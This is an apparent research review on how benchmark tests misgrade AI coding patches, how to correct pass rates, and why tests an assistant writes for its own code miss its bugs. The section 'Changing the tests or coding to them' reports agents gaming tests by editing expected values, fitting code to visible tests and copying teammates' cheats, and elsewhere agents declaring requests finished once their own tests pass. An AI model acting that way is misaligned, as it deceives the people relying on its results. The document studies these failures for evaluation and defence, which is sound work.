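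Researchers found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, 170 of 599 passing patches (28%) were wrong in Lite and 92 of 584 (16%) were wrong in Verified. These percentages cover only tasks with known weak tests, so they can't be used as error rates for the whole benchmark.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in SWE-bench's grading program, which reads the printed log to see which tests passed. It misread the names of some tests whose log entries ran over two lines. With a corrected parser, they identified 79 wrong patches in Verified that had counted as passing.

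Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched much harder, in two stages. First, a program traces which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them, and a language model writes tests to run those that the existing tests miss. Second, a model writes mutants, which are copies of the reference patch with a small deliberate fault. If a mutant passes all the tests so far, the model writes a new test to reject it. Searching for unrun lines raised the number of tasks on which the new tests caught at least one bad patch only from 190 to 198. Adding the mutants raised it to 251, which fits the earlier evidence that a test can run a line of code without checking it.

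The researchers then re-scored the top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or just under 20%. The leading entry fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, and scores dropped by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The tests from *UTBoost* had rejected only 105 of the same patches, or about 1%.

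New tests can also be too strict. When the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 in which the new tests required a detail peculiar to the reference patch, and they corrected these before calculating the scores. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15% of the total.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django task asks for a change in how the program passes on a database password. The new tests rejected 25 patches for this task because the patches would fail if the password were stored as a number instead of text. The reference patch handles this case, but the issue doesn't mention it, at least in *SWE-ABS*'s summary. Whether those patches are wrong depends on how much a developer should be expected to anticipate.

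*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. The Django task django-11276 changes the output of `escape()`, which converts special characters into codes that are safe to put on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, has to reverse that conversion before it turns web addresses into links. The reference patch updates both functions. A patch from the coding agent Trae updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` was still written for the old codes. Trae's patch passed because the developers' tests checked only the output of `escape()`.

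Li and colleagues find gaps like this by making small changes to the reference patch and keeping the variants that behave differently but still pass every existing test. One such variant altered the logic in `urlize()`, which showed that no existing test checked that logic. A language model then wrote a test that runs both functions in sequence. The reference patch passes this test, but the variant and Trae's patch fail it.

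To avoid tests that were too strict, Li and colleagues also rewrote the reference patch in ways that don't affect its behaviour, and dropped any new test that failed on the rewritten code. For 77% of the Verified tasks, at least one altered patch passed the original tests. The extra tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

On the same benchmark, estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from about 1% to 20%. Much of the difference probably comes from how hard each team looked for faults. A gentle search misses some, but an aggressive search starts to count reasonable differences as faults. I would treat 1% as clearly too low because later searches found so many more, but I am also somewhat sceptical of the 20% figure.

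A fair score has to account for both wrong patches that pass and correct patches that fail, but each of these studies also corrected only one kind of error. SWE-ABS searched the passing patches for wrong ones and lowered the average entry's score by 14.6 points. Aggarwal and Hu searched the failing patches for correct ones, which could have added up to 12 points.

### Correcting the pass rate

Let c be the true share of an assistant's patches that are correct, s the chance that a correct patch passes the tests, and f the chance that a wrong patch passes. Correct patches that pass make up sc of the total, and wrong patches that pass make up f(1 − c). The pass rate p is the sum of the two:

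p = sc + f(1 − c)

The right-hand side can be rearranged as f + (s − f)c, which gives:

c = (p − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes.

Take some invented values. An assistant has a pass rate of 60%, 85% of correct patches pass, and so do 20% of wrong ones. Then c = (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.20), or about 0.615. For 1,000 patches, this works out as follows:

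| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 523 | 92 | 615 |
| Wrong | 77 | 308 | 385 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is only 1.5 percentage points below the true share of correct patches, because the 92 correct patches that fail nearly offset the 77 wrong ones that pass. But both kinds of error still hurt a team that merges whatever passes. About 13% of the patches it merges (77 of 600) are wrong, and it discards 92 correct ones.

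Correcting only one kind of error can make the score less accurate. If someone loosened the strict tests until every correct patch passed, without letting in any more wrong ones, the pass rate would rise to 69%. That would be nearly 8 points too high, whereas the original rate was 1.5 points too low.

### Where to get the two error rates

Published error rates need careful reading. Datacurve audited SWE-Bench Pro by running ten AI model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks, for 900 attempts in total. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve rounds these to "8% false positives and 25% false negatives".

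VentureBeat's wording suggests conditional rates, so that 24% of the correct patches failed and 8.5% of the wrong ones passed. In that case s is 0.76 and f is 0.085. But people also use "false positives" and "false negatives" for shares of all attempts, and Datacurve's phrase fits either meaning. Suppose an assistant has a pass rate of 50%:

| Meaning of 8.5% and 24% | Patches that are correct | Passing patches that are wrong |
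|---|---|---|
| Conditional rates | 61.5% | 6.5% |
| Shares of all attempts | 65.5% | 17% |

The corrected scores are fairly close, but the share of passing patches that are wrong differs by more than a factor of two. It is better not to use these figures in the formula until it is clear from the underlying counts which meaning is right.

The audit's results also call for caution because it covered only thirty tasks, a small sample regardless of the number of attempts, and used a language model as the judge. Datacurve also has an interest in the result, because the audit gave its own DeepSWE much lower figures of 0.3% and 1.1%.

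The best source is a hand-checked sample of the assistant's own patches. Reviewers should examine both passing and failing patches without knowing which are which. They need a written definition of "correct", such as resolving the problem in the description and closely related cases without breaking anything else. They should also be free to run the code on inputs the tests left out, like an order of exactly 50. It helps to spread the sample over as many tasks as possible, because patches for the same task tend to share the same problem.

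Suppose that 300 of an assistant's 500 patches pass, and reviewers check 100 from each group. They judge that 87 of the 100 passing patches are correct, and 23 of the 100 failing ones. The estimate of c comes straight from these results:

c = 0.60 × 0.87 + 0.40 × 0.23 = 0.614

The same figures give the error rates. Correct patches that pass make up 0.60 × 0.87 = 0.522 of the total, so s = 0.522 / 0.614, or 0.85. Wrong patches that pass make up 0.60 × 0.13 = 0.078 of the total, so f = 0.078 / 0.386, or 0.20. The 87% is the chance that a passing patch is correct, whereas s is the chance that a correct patch passes, so s cannot be read directly off the 87%.

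After an evaluator has hand-checked a sample of an assistant's patches, the formula is useful if the same assistant attempts the same kind of task again, for example after its instructions change, and nobody has time for another review. The evaluator doesn't need the formula for the original set of patches.

Checking 200 patches by hand still leaves considerable uncertainty. If 13 of 100 passing patches are found to be wrong, the 95% interval for the share of passing patches that are wrong is roughly 8% to 21%, and the estimate of c could be off by about 5 points either way. Reviewers also make mistakes. In OpenAI's audit of Pro, five trained engineers reviewed each task, yet their views of what was wrong with a task matched the AI agents' in only 74% of cases.

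### When the correction fails

The formula divides by s − f, so it magnifies errors. With the values above, each percentage point of error in the pass rate becomes about 1.5 points in c. When tests are worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones, s and f are closer together and the errors grow larger. The formula can also give impossible results. An assistant with a pass rate of 15% would score minus 8% correct, which would mean that f is too high for that assistant or that the sample is too small.

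A more serious problem is that s and f depend on the assistant. When SWE-ABS re-scored the entries, the first-place entry lost 21% of its passing patches and the second-place entry lost 16%, so the second overtook the first. The error rates also depend on the tasks, since overly strict tests are concentrated in the tasks assistants find hardest. As an assistant improves, its remaining mistakes may be subtler and less likely to be caught by tests, in which case f will rise.

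Contamination can make the rates differ between assistants. Suppose two assistants both write correct patches 60% of the time, and 20% of each one's wrong patches pass. The first was trained on many of the tasks and often uses the function names and messages that the tests require, so 95% of its correct patches pass. The second wasn't, and only 80% of its correct patches pass. Their pass rates are 65% and 56%. If an evaluator corrects both scores using the same s of 0.85, they become 69% and 55%. The correction widens the gap from 9 points to 14, even though the assistants are equally good. To avoid this, an evaluator has to hand-check a separate sample for each assistant.

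Separate samples don't solve the problem of memorised solutions, though. If an assistant reproduces the reference patch from memory, reviewers will rightly mark it as correct, and c will be accurate for those tasks. But c will be a poor guide to how the assistant would do on a company's private code next month. Ganhotra argues that anyone who publishes a benchmark score should also publish one for the cleaner part of the benchmark, along with the results of any audit. This is difficult for Pro because OpenAI published its audit's estimate of how many tasks were broken but did not list them.

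## Why tests written by the assistant miss its own bugs

Self-generated tests, which an AI coding assistant writes for its own code, find far fewer of its bugs than their number or coverage would suggest. A project that uses an assistant often has plenty of these tests, written along with the code, and nearly all of them pass. Because held-out tests take a lot of work to write, it is tempting to treat those passes as evidence that the code works.

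The assistant's tests miss its own bugs for four separate reasons. The assistant may copy the expected values from what its code does. It may misread the request and then write both the code and the tests to fit the misreading. A test-writing tool may rewrite or delete failing tests until everything passes. The assistant may also change the tests, or write code that passes them without completing the task.

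### Expected values copied from the code

An assistant asked for more tests of the online shop's free-shipping rule may take the expected fee from its own faulty condition, "greater than 50". If the usual fee is 5, it writes this test:

```
def test_order_of_exactly_50():
    assert shipping_fee(50) == 5
```

The test passes, and because it uses the right input, a reviewer may conclude that somebody has thought about the limit. When a developer later corrects the condition to "50 or more", the test fails. A test that passes on faulty code and fails once someone fixes the fault is called fault-enforcing. The developer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong, and may undo the fix if they trust the test.

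*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) found that when language models wrote expected values for Java programs, those values mostly reflected what the code did rather than what it was meant to do. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how many bugs this hides when a model tests code it has just written.

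The researchers had five models solve short Python exercises. Among the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, they dropped any that failed more than half of the exercise's reference tests and kept at most one per exercise, the one that failed the fewest. The models then wrote tests either in the same conversation as the faulty code, as when a developer asks for code and then for tests, or in a new conversation containing only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution.

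Tests from the new conversation detected 25% of the faults, and tests from the same conversation detected about 14%. The gap appeared for all five models and ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points.

When the code was in view, adding the task description raised detection by only 1.9 points on average. Removing the code and leaving the description raised it by another 13.2 points. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to check its own tests afterwards, didn't raise detection to that level either. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests, but they still detected fewer faults than tests written from the description alone.

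Coverage wouldn't have revealed the problem. For every model, tests from the description and tests from the same conversation as the code both ran at least 95% of the lines on average. The difference seems to lie in the expected values. Tests from the description often triggered fewer of the faults, meaning that they ran fewer inputs on which the faulty and correct programs differ, but they detected more because their expected values were correct more often. The shop's test at 50 triggers the bug but passes because it expects the faulty result.

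The 14% figure won't carry over to other work, because it comes from small exercises, mostly small models and deliberately hard faults. The gap between the two ways of writing tests is more informative, because the faults were the same in both.

Assistants usually write the code first. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) covers 5,439 agent patches that changed tests. In 52% of them, the agent wrote all the tests in the final patch after its last necessary edit to the code. It wrote at least one of those tests before that edit in only 17% of the patches.

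### One misreading in both the code and the tests

Hiding the code from the assistant while it writes tests doesn't help if it misreads the request again. If the request is for free shipping on orders of "50 or more" and the assistant takes this to mean "more than 50", it will expect a shipping charge on an order of 50 even if it has never seen the code.

An agent can also leave out the test that would expose a bug, because it overlooks the same case in both the code and the tests. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. If the agent doesn't think of empty lists, it fixes and tests the function only for other lists, so the bug remains even though every expected value in the tests is correct.

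Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied a misreading very similar to the shop's. They trained a small model to take "at most n" to mean "less than n". The model then wrote tasks using the phrase and programs to solve them, and the researchers ran those programs to produce an answer key. They could check 431 of the tasks from the first round of one run, and the answer key had the misreading in all of them.

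The researchers also tried using the key to correct the model. After three rounds of training on its own key, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time on questions where the misreading mattered. With a key from a copy of the model without the misreading, it gave the right answer 23% to 58% of the time. Running a program shows what the program does, so running it couldn't correct the model's mistake about what the program was for. Because the researchers planted this misreading, their experiment shows how a misreading survives but doesn't measure how often assistants have one.

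Asking the same model to try again is a weaker check than it seems. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), separate solutions to a problem often share a fault even when they fail on different inputs. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from the same mistaken approach. This evidence covers programs, not tests, but a model that repeats a mistake when it rewrites a program may well repeat it when it works out a test's expected values.

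### Tools that keep only passing tests

Even if the assistant reads the request correctly while writing tests, the correct test may be changed or discarded. A test that expects free shipping at 50 will fail on the shop's code, as it should. But many test-generation tools treat the code as correct. When a test fails, they have the model repair it, in this case by changing the expected fee from 0 to 5, and they discard the test if the repair doesn't work.

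Under this rule, no accepted test can reveal a fault already in the code, because a test that revealed one would fail on the current code and be rejected.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured what happens when a tool follows this rule on faulty changes to real projects. They used three large Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. The experiment had five steps:

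1. The researchers took 145 merged pull requests and treated the merged code as correct.
2. They made mutants by altering the functions that each pull request had changed, for example by swapping a comparison or changing a constant. This gave 60,780 mutants.
3. They discarded every mutant that the project's own tests caught, on the assumption that a team would not have merged it.
4. A language model compared each remaining mutant with the correct code and had up to eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. This step removed mutants that behave just like the original, and left 17,538.
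5. Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to write an ordinary test for each mutant. It saw the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the differences between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed and ran the changed lines.

Changing "50 or more" to "more than 50" is exactly the kind of fault that the researchers injected in step 2.

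They ran the 16,416 resulting tests on both the faulty and the correct code, and sorted them into four classes:

| Class | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

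In one SciPy example, the bug reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function normally caused an error. The generated test required that error, so it passed on the buggy code and would fail once someone fixed the function.

An ordinary tool would have discarded all the fault-revealing tests in the table. The researchers kept tests that still failed after the sixth turn to see what the usual rule discards. Had they applied that rule, between 11% and 29% of the accepted tests, depending on the project, would have enforced the fault, and the rest would have been weak. The model may also have been better at finding faults than the table suggests, because the repairs may have stopped some tests from revealing faults they had revealed at first.

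The exact percentages are uncertain because pull requests differed so much. For SciPy, the 95% interval for fault-enforcing tests runs from 8% to 26%. But fault-enforcing tests were at least three times as common as fault-revealing ones in every project.

### How long fault-enforcing tests last

Later work on a project rarely exposes these tests, because developers ordinarily have no reason to reconsider an expected value while the test passes. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and its fault-enforcing test through up to 49 later pull requests, putting the fault back into the code each time. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the other pairs dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. A generated test began to catch its fault in only seven cases, each time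 because changes elsewhere had made the fault cause a crash.

The researchers also simulated a project that keeps merging faulty changes along with the tests that enforce them, until the code contains up to 24 faults. By the end, the generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults. The developers' own tests caught 30% of the accumulated faults in SciPy, 21% in pandas and 14% in Qiskit.

Those three figures are minimums. Some of the developers' tests failed only when all the faults were present together, so the researchers couldn't tell which fault was responsible. Counting every such case would raise the figures to 57%, 41% and 34%. Detection was also low partly because the experiment kept only faults that the developers' tests had originally missed.

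### What injected faults leave unproven

The 8–17% range is the share of fault-enforcing tests only among those written for code that already contained a fault that the project's tests had missed. If one change in ten contained such a fault, only about 1% to 2% of all the generated tests would be fault-enforcing.

It is also unclear how well the range applies to real bugs. A mutant usually differs from correct code by one small edit, while an assistant's bug may come from a forgotten case or a misunderstood request. The names and comments around a mutant still describe the correct behaviour, so the model has a chance to notice the error. An assistant that has misunderstood the request may write names and comments that match the bug, so its tests might enforce real bugs more often. But they might also enforce them less often, because some real bugs are obvious and a mutation such as a swapped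 comparison is easy to overlook.

The model in this experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, is small, and it was testing other people's code with faults it had not introduced. A stronger model might notice more faults, but that would not help much if the tool still discarded every failing test, because that rule causes this part of the problem regardless of the model or the kind of fault.

### Changing the tests or coding to them

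The mistakes so far have been honest ones, but an assistant that can edit a project's tests can also get a passing result without fixing the code. If a colleague had written a correct test for an order of 50, the assistant could change the test's expected fee to 5. It could also leave the tests alone and write code that gets the tested cases right without following the general rule.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking their instructions. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Many also copied cheats marked as rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and after seeing an accepted cheat it reported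 the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Those problems put unusual pressure on the agents, because honest work could not pass. Tampering looks much rarer in ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 steps of work by four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of them, mostly because the tasks called for new tests, but their versions of the tests never passed when the original tests failed. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, only 3 of the 472 fixes that touched test files removed tests.

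Counting deleted tests can miss changed tests that now accept a bug. In the same study, most of the test files that Codex changed were regenerated "golden files", which are stored copies of a program's expected output. Developers may well need to regenerate these after an intended change, but doing so records any bug in the new output as correct.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined code that fits the visible tests too closely. Agents built large programs, such as databases and compilers, using visible tests that checked each feature separately. Held-out tests then checked the same features in combination. Almost every agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the held-out scores were lower, by 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code. The gap was generally wider for larger programs and weaker models.

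Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Some of their agents clearly did that. But an honest programmer who overlooked how two features interact would leave the same kind of gap, so the gap doesn't show how often agents cheat. In either case, an evaluator who saw only the visible tests would overrate the program.

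### What self-generated tests are good for

Self-generated tests are still useful for catching crashes, which a test can detect without specifying the right answer. If the shop's checkout crashed on an empty basket, any test that used an empty basket would fail. They can also catch later mistakes in code that works today. The assistant's test that an order of 80 ships free is correct, and it will fail if somebody breaks that part of the rule next year.

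Tests can also help an assistant while it is still coding. Tao and colleagues measured this with a system that separates testing from repair. One agent writes a test from the issue alone, without seeing any attempted fix, and the test has to fail on the original code. A second agent then writes and revises the fix but can't change the test. With GPT-5.6 as both agents, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was only 0.7 points.

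A smaller model, Qwen-3.5-35B, fell from 61.2% to 57.3% on Verified with its own tests, but rose to 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6. The likely reason is that 88% of GPT-5.6's tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch, compared with 22% of Qwen's. A bad test can lead an agent to abandon a correct fix. The improvements also required extra computing time, and some of them may be due to having more chances to revise.

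Just telling an agent to write more tests seems to do little. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the researchers encouraged two models to write new test files and discouraged two others, then compared each with its usual performance on the 500 Verified tasks:

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
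|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

Input tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads, and they account for much of the cost of a run. All four differences in tasks solved could be due to chance. But both models that wrote fewer tests solved slightly fewer tasks, and Kimi's loss could be as large as 6 points, so writing tests may still help modestly.

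Chen and colleagues also found that the agents' test files had more statements that print a value than statements that check one. Printing helps an agent see what its code is doing, but a test file that only prints values will pass whenever the code runs without crashing.

These results agree with those of Tao and colleagues if the benefit depends on where the tests come from. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) also suggests that the source matters. In its experiments, tests drawn from a written specification were the most useful for repairing code, especially because they covered invalid inputs and unusual cases that models tend to miss.

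### Why helpful tests can give a misleading score

A test can improve code and still be a poor way to grade it. If an assistant writes 100 changes, 30 of them faulty, and its own tests catch 14% of the faulty ones, as in the Python exercises, the tests flag about four changes. The other 96% pass, although only 70% of the changes are correct. After the assistant repairs those four, 74 changes are correct and all 100 pass, so the score gives no indication that 26 are still faulty.

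Comparing two assistants this way can make the better one look worse. If a second assistant also wrote 30 faulty changes but its tests caught half of them, its initial pass rate would be 85%, lower than the first assistant's because its tests are better. After repairs, both would score 100%, even though the second would have 85 correct changes and the first would have 74.

Current agents also write tests that miss their own bugs. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models series of 20 requests, in which each request built on the code from the previous ones. The agents tended to report a request as finished once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance that the work was wrong. Depending on the model, between 16% and 34% of requests failed hidden tests. A request failed about twice as often when it built on code that was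 already broken, and the agents seldom went back and repaired the earlier mistake.

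## How to check tests the assistant wrote before relying on them

Some of the tests an assistant writes are good, and a team can check how far to trust a particular set. The fastest check takes seconds but catches only useless tests. To catch a wrong expected value, someone who knows what the code is for usually has to spend time on the tests.

### Run the new tests on the old code

A test of new behaviour should fail on the code from before the change. If it passes there, it doesn't detect what the change did. FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of whether maintainers would merge a change, automates this check. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) call it the "reverse-classical" criterion in *Introducing FrontierCode*. The grader runs the assistant's tests on the original code, and the assistant meets the criterion only if they fail. This catches tests that check nothing, such as those that only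 print a value, and tests of something unrelated to the request.

Running the tests on the old code and then the new code is much worse at catching wrong expected values. Suppose the online shop's assistant creates the function `shipping_fee` as part of the free-shipping change. The old code has no such function, so every test that calls it fails there, including the one that wrongly expects a fee of 5 on an order of 50. That test then passes on the new code, as a good test would.

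If the function had already existed and charged 5 for shipping on every order, the wrong test would have passed on the old code and the check would have flagged it. But the check would also have flagged the correct test that an order of 20 is still charged for shipping. A team that deleted every flagged test would lose the tests that protect behaviour that should stay the same.

It is better to require only tests of new behaviour to fail, and to read why they fail. A message that the fee on an order of 80 was 5 instead of 0 shows that the test detected the missing rule, while a message that `shipping_fee` doesn't exist shows very little.

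### Count the small faults that the tests notice

Mutation testing takes longer because it reruns the tests on many mutants of the program. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them gets a different result from it than from the original program. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill them and the calculation leaves them out. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) defines the mutation score as:

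mutation score = killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants)

The shop's faulty code charges 0 if the total is greater than 50, and 5 otherwise. A tool could make eight mutants of it: five by replacing "greater than" with each of the other comparisons, one by changing 50 to 51, one by charging 5 where the code charges 0, and one by charging 0 where it charges 5. If orders come in whole amounts, the scores work out as follows:

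| Tests | Mutants killed | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pays 5, 80 pays 0 | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| The same, plus 50 pays 5 | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| The same, plus 50 pays 5 and 51 pays 0 | 8 of 8 | 100% |

All four tests pass on the shop's code, and together they get a perfect mutation score. But the test at 50 kills the mutant "50 or more", which is the correct rule, so the score went up because the tests now reject the correct program. A mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes to the program's current behaviour, so on faulty code a high score can mean that the tests would reject a fix.

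The surviving mutants are often more useful than the score. With only the first two tests, the "50 or more" mutant survives. Someone who saw this would have to decide whether an order of exactly 50 ships free, and would find the bug. An assistant told to kill the mutant might write the test that expects 5.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses mutants to generate tests. In late 2024, the tool went through 10,795 Android classes, created privacy faults that the existing tests missed, and wrote 571 tests to catch them. Of these tests, 277 ran no new lines, so a tool that selected tests by coverage would have discarded them. In trials at WhatsApp and Messenger, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. But the tool can't find faults already in the code, because it presents the existing class to the model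 as correct and keeps only tests that pass on that class.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that looks for bugs in the change itself. A language model infers what a change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. The system turns each risk into a mutant of the old code, writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutant, and runs those tests on the new code. At least one test failed for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 4.0% when the system did not try to infer the purpose.

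A test failure may reveal a bug or just an intended change in behaviour. Researchers asked engineers about 41 failures, and the engineers confirmed eight as bugs, four of them serious. That is a low rate, but dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes.

This approach would have missed the shop's bug. It keeps only tests that pass on the old code, which charged for shipping on every order, so it would have discarded any test that expects an order of 50 to ship free. It is good at finding what a change breaks, but not mistakes in new behaviour.

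### Run the tests on patches known to be right or wrong

Tests should accept any correct patch for an issue and reject any incorrect one. In *SWEPATCHTEST* (October 2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark they built to measure this. They started with 1,144 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. After an audit by a language model and a manual review, they dropped tasks whose official tests were weak or tied to one way of writing the fix. They also dropped tasks for which a panel of assistants consistently wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch. This left 619 tasks.

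For each task, the researchers collected patches from 23 models and ran the official tests on them, labelling patches that passed as correct and the rest as incorrect. They then removed near-duplicates and kept at most 128 patches of each kind per task. The final collection has 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 incorrect ones, or about 45 and 89 per task.

Twelve assistants wrote tests for every task. These are the results for four of them:

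| Model | Tests fail on old code and pass on reference patch | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every patch judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column also requires the tests to fail on the old code and pass on the reference patch. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites that met that requirement, about 84% still misjudged at least one other patch. The first three models are too close on the last column to rank.

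The 9.2% figure makes the tests look worse than they are. A task has 133 patches on average, and a single wrong label prevents even flawless tests from getting a perfect result. If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, flawless tests would match all 133 labels only 26% of the time.

Some labels are open to dispute. In one task from the web server Caddy, the official tests check the order of a list of addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol's test also requires an error when a certain setting is empty, which the official tests don't. The issue mentions neither requirement, so it is hard to call either set of tests wrong.

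The acceptance and rejection rates are more informative because a few bad labels would barely change them. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted 50% of the correct patches and at most 11% of the incorrect ones. Suppose a team used tests with those rates to grade an assistant whose patches are correct 70% of the time. About 38% of the patches would pass (0.50 × 0.70 + 0.11 × 0.30), and about 91% of those would be correct. The tests would work as a filter, but they would reject half of the correct patches and make the assistant's score far too low.

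A company can run a small version of this check on its own past issues, using the merged fix, some drafts that reviewers rejected, and a few patches from other assistants. Most of the effort goes into judging which patches are correct. The check will still miss any mistake that none of the incorrect patches makes. It will also miss a mistake that the reviewers share, because they would label the faulty patches as correct.

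### Get the tests from a separate source

A separate agent can write the tests, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that this helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation from its code, explanations or tests. Results from Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that it is safest to write the tests from the request before any code exists.

Tests written from the specification alone can still be unreliable. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write such tests, then ran them on a correct human implementation and on wrong implementations by the model that wrote the tests. Claude Fable 5's test suites rejected only 13% of the wrong implementations, and only 56% of the suites passed the correct one. GLM-5.2's suites rejected 84% of the wrong implementations, but only 42% passed the correct one. The 13% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only seven projects,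 and its 95% interval runs from 1% to 29%.

Using a different model helps, but probably less than one might hope. The best evidence comes from programs rather than tests. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI agent systems in three languages. Of a million random inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

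Many of the programs had the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

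*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* measured how much reliability a team gains by running five programs and taking the majority answer. When the programs came from different models, the gain was 44% of what it would have been if they had failed independently, compared with 24% when all five came from one model. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where a second program would be most useful as a check.

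How capable the model writing the tests is may matter more than whether it also wrote the code. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines repairs to programs after updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite changed how some functions behaved. It reports that tests from the strongest model worked best, and that models' tests of their own repairs were no worse than tests from other models. This comparison covers only 21 tasks and wasn't part of the original plan, so it doesn't settle the question.

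In the same study, the repaired programs had to behave as they did before the update, so the researchers got the expected values by running the old program on the old software. A model only had to suggest inputs. Tests with only typical inputs let through 41% of all possible wrong repairs. Adding three inputs from a model that had seen only the release note and the visible requirements cut this to 7%. One input that the researchers wrote did about as well, at 6.5%. Inputs from two weaker models did not pass the study's planned tests.

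Models have been less reliable at supplying expected values. In *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT difficult programs with their specifications and asked for tests that would expose bugs. Only 6.3% of the resulting test failures revealed real bugs, and most of the rest came from wrong expected values. Current models are much stronger, but the low acceptance rates in SWEPatchTest suggest that the problem remains.

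It therefore makes sense to let an assistant propose inputs and have a person supply the expected results. For the shop, the assistant might list orders of 0, 20, 49, 50, 51 and 80, and whoever set the shipping policy would write the fee beside each. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require reading any code. It works best if the person can't see the assistant's answers, because it is easy to accept a fee of 5 for an order of 50 without checking it. The method can still fail if nobody lists the input that matters or if the person also has the rule wrong.

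### Compare several solutions when nobody has the answers

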